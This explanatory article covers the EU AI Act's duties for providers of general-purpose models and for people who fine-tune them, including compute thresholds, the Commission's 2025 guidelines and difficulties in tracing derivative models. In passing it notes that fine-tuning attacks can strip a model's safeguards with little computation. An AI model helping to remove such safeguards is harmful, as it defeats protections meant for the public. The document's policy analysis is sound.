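The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, to document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with openly licensed weights are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect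 the model against theft.

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model could become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold for fine-tuning at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. If the model doesn't have systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold has obligations only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

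Very few derivative models will come close. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as pre-training, so someone modifying the larger Olmo 3 model would have to train it on about 1.8 trillion tokens. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about one six-thousandth as many. LoRA takes less computation per token than full fine-tuning.

A computation threshold spares small developers from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger because removing a model's safeguards takes little training. Someone who removes them will almost never use enough computation to count as a provider under the guidelines. Other laws still apply to what people do with the modified model, and a company that builds a product on one has separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

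The original developer remains responsible for the model it released but can't monitor every later version. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises this difficulty and encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

Enforcement also depends on knowing where a derivative model came from. Comparing two models' weights can often show whether they are related, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on models merged from several others, where more than one developer may have contributed to a harmful ability.
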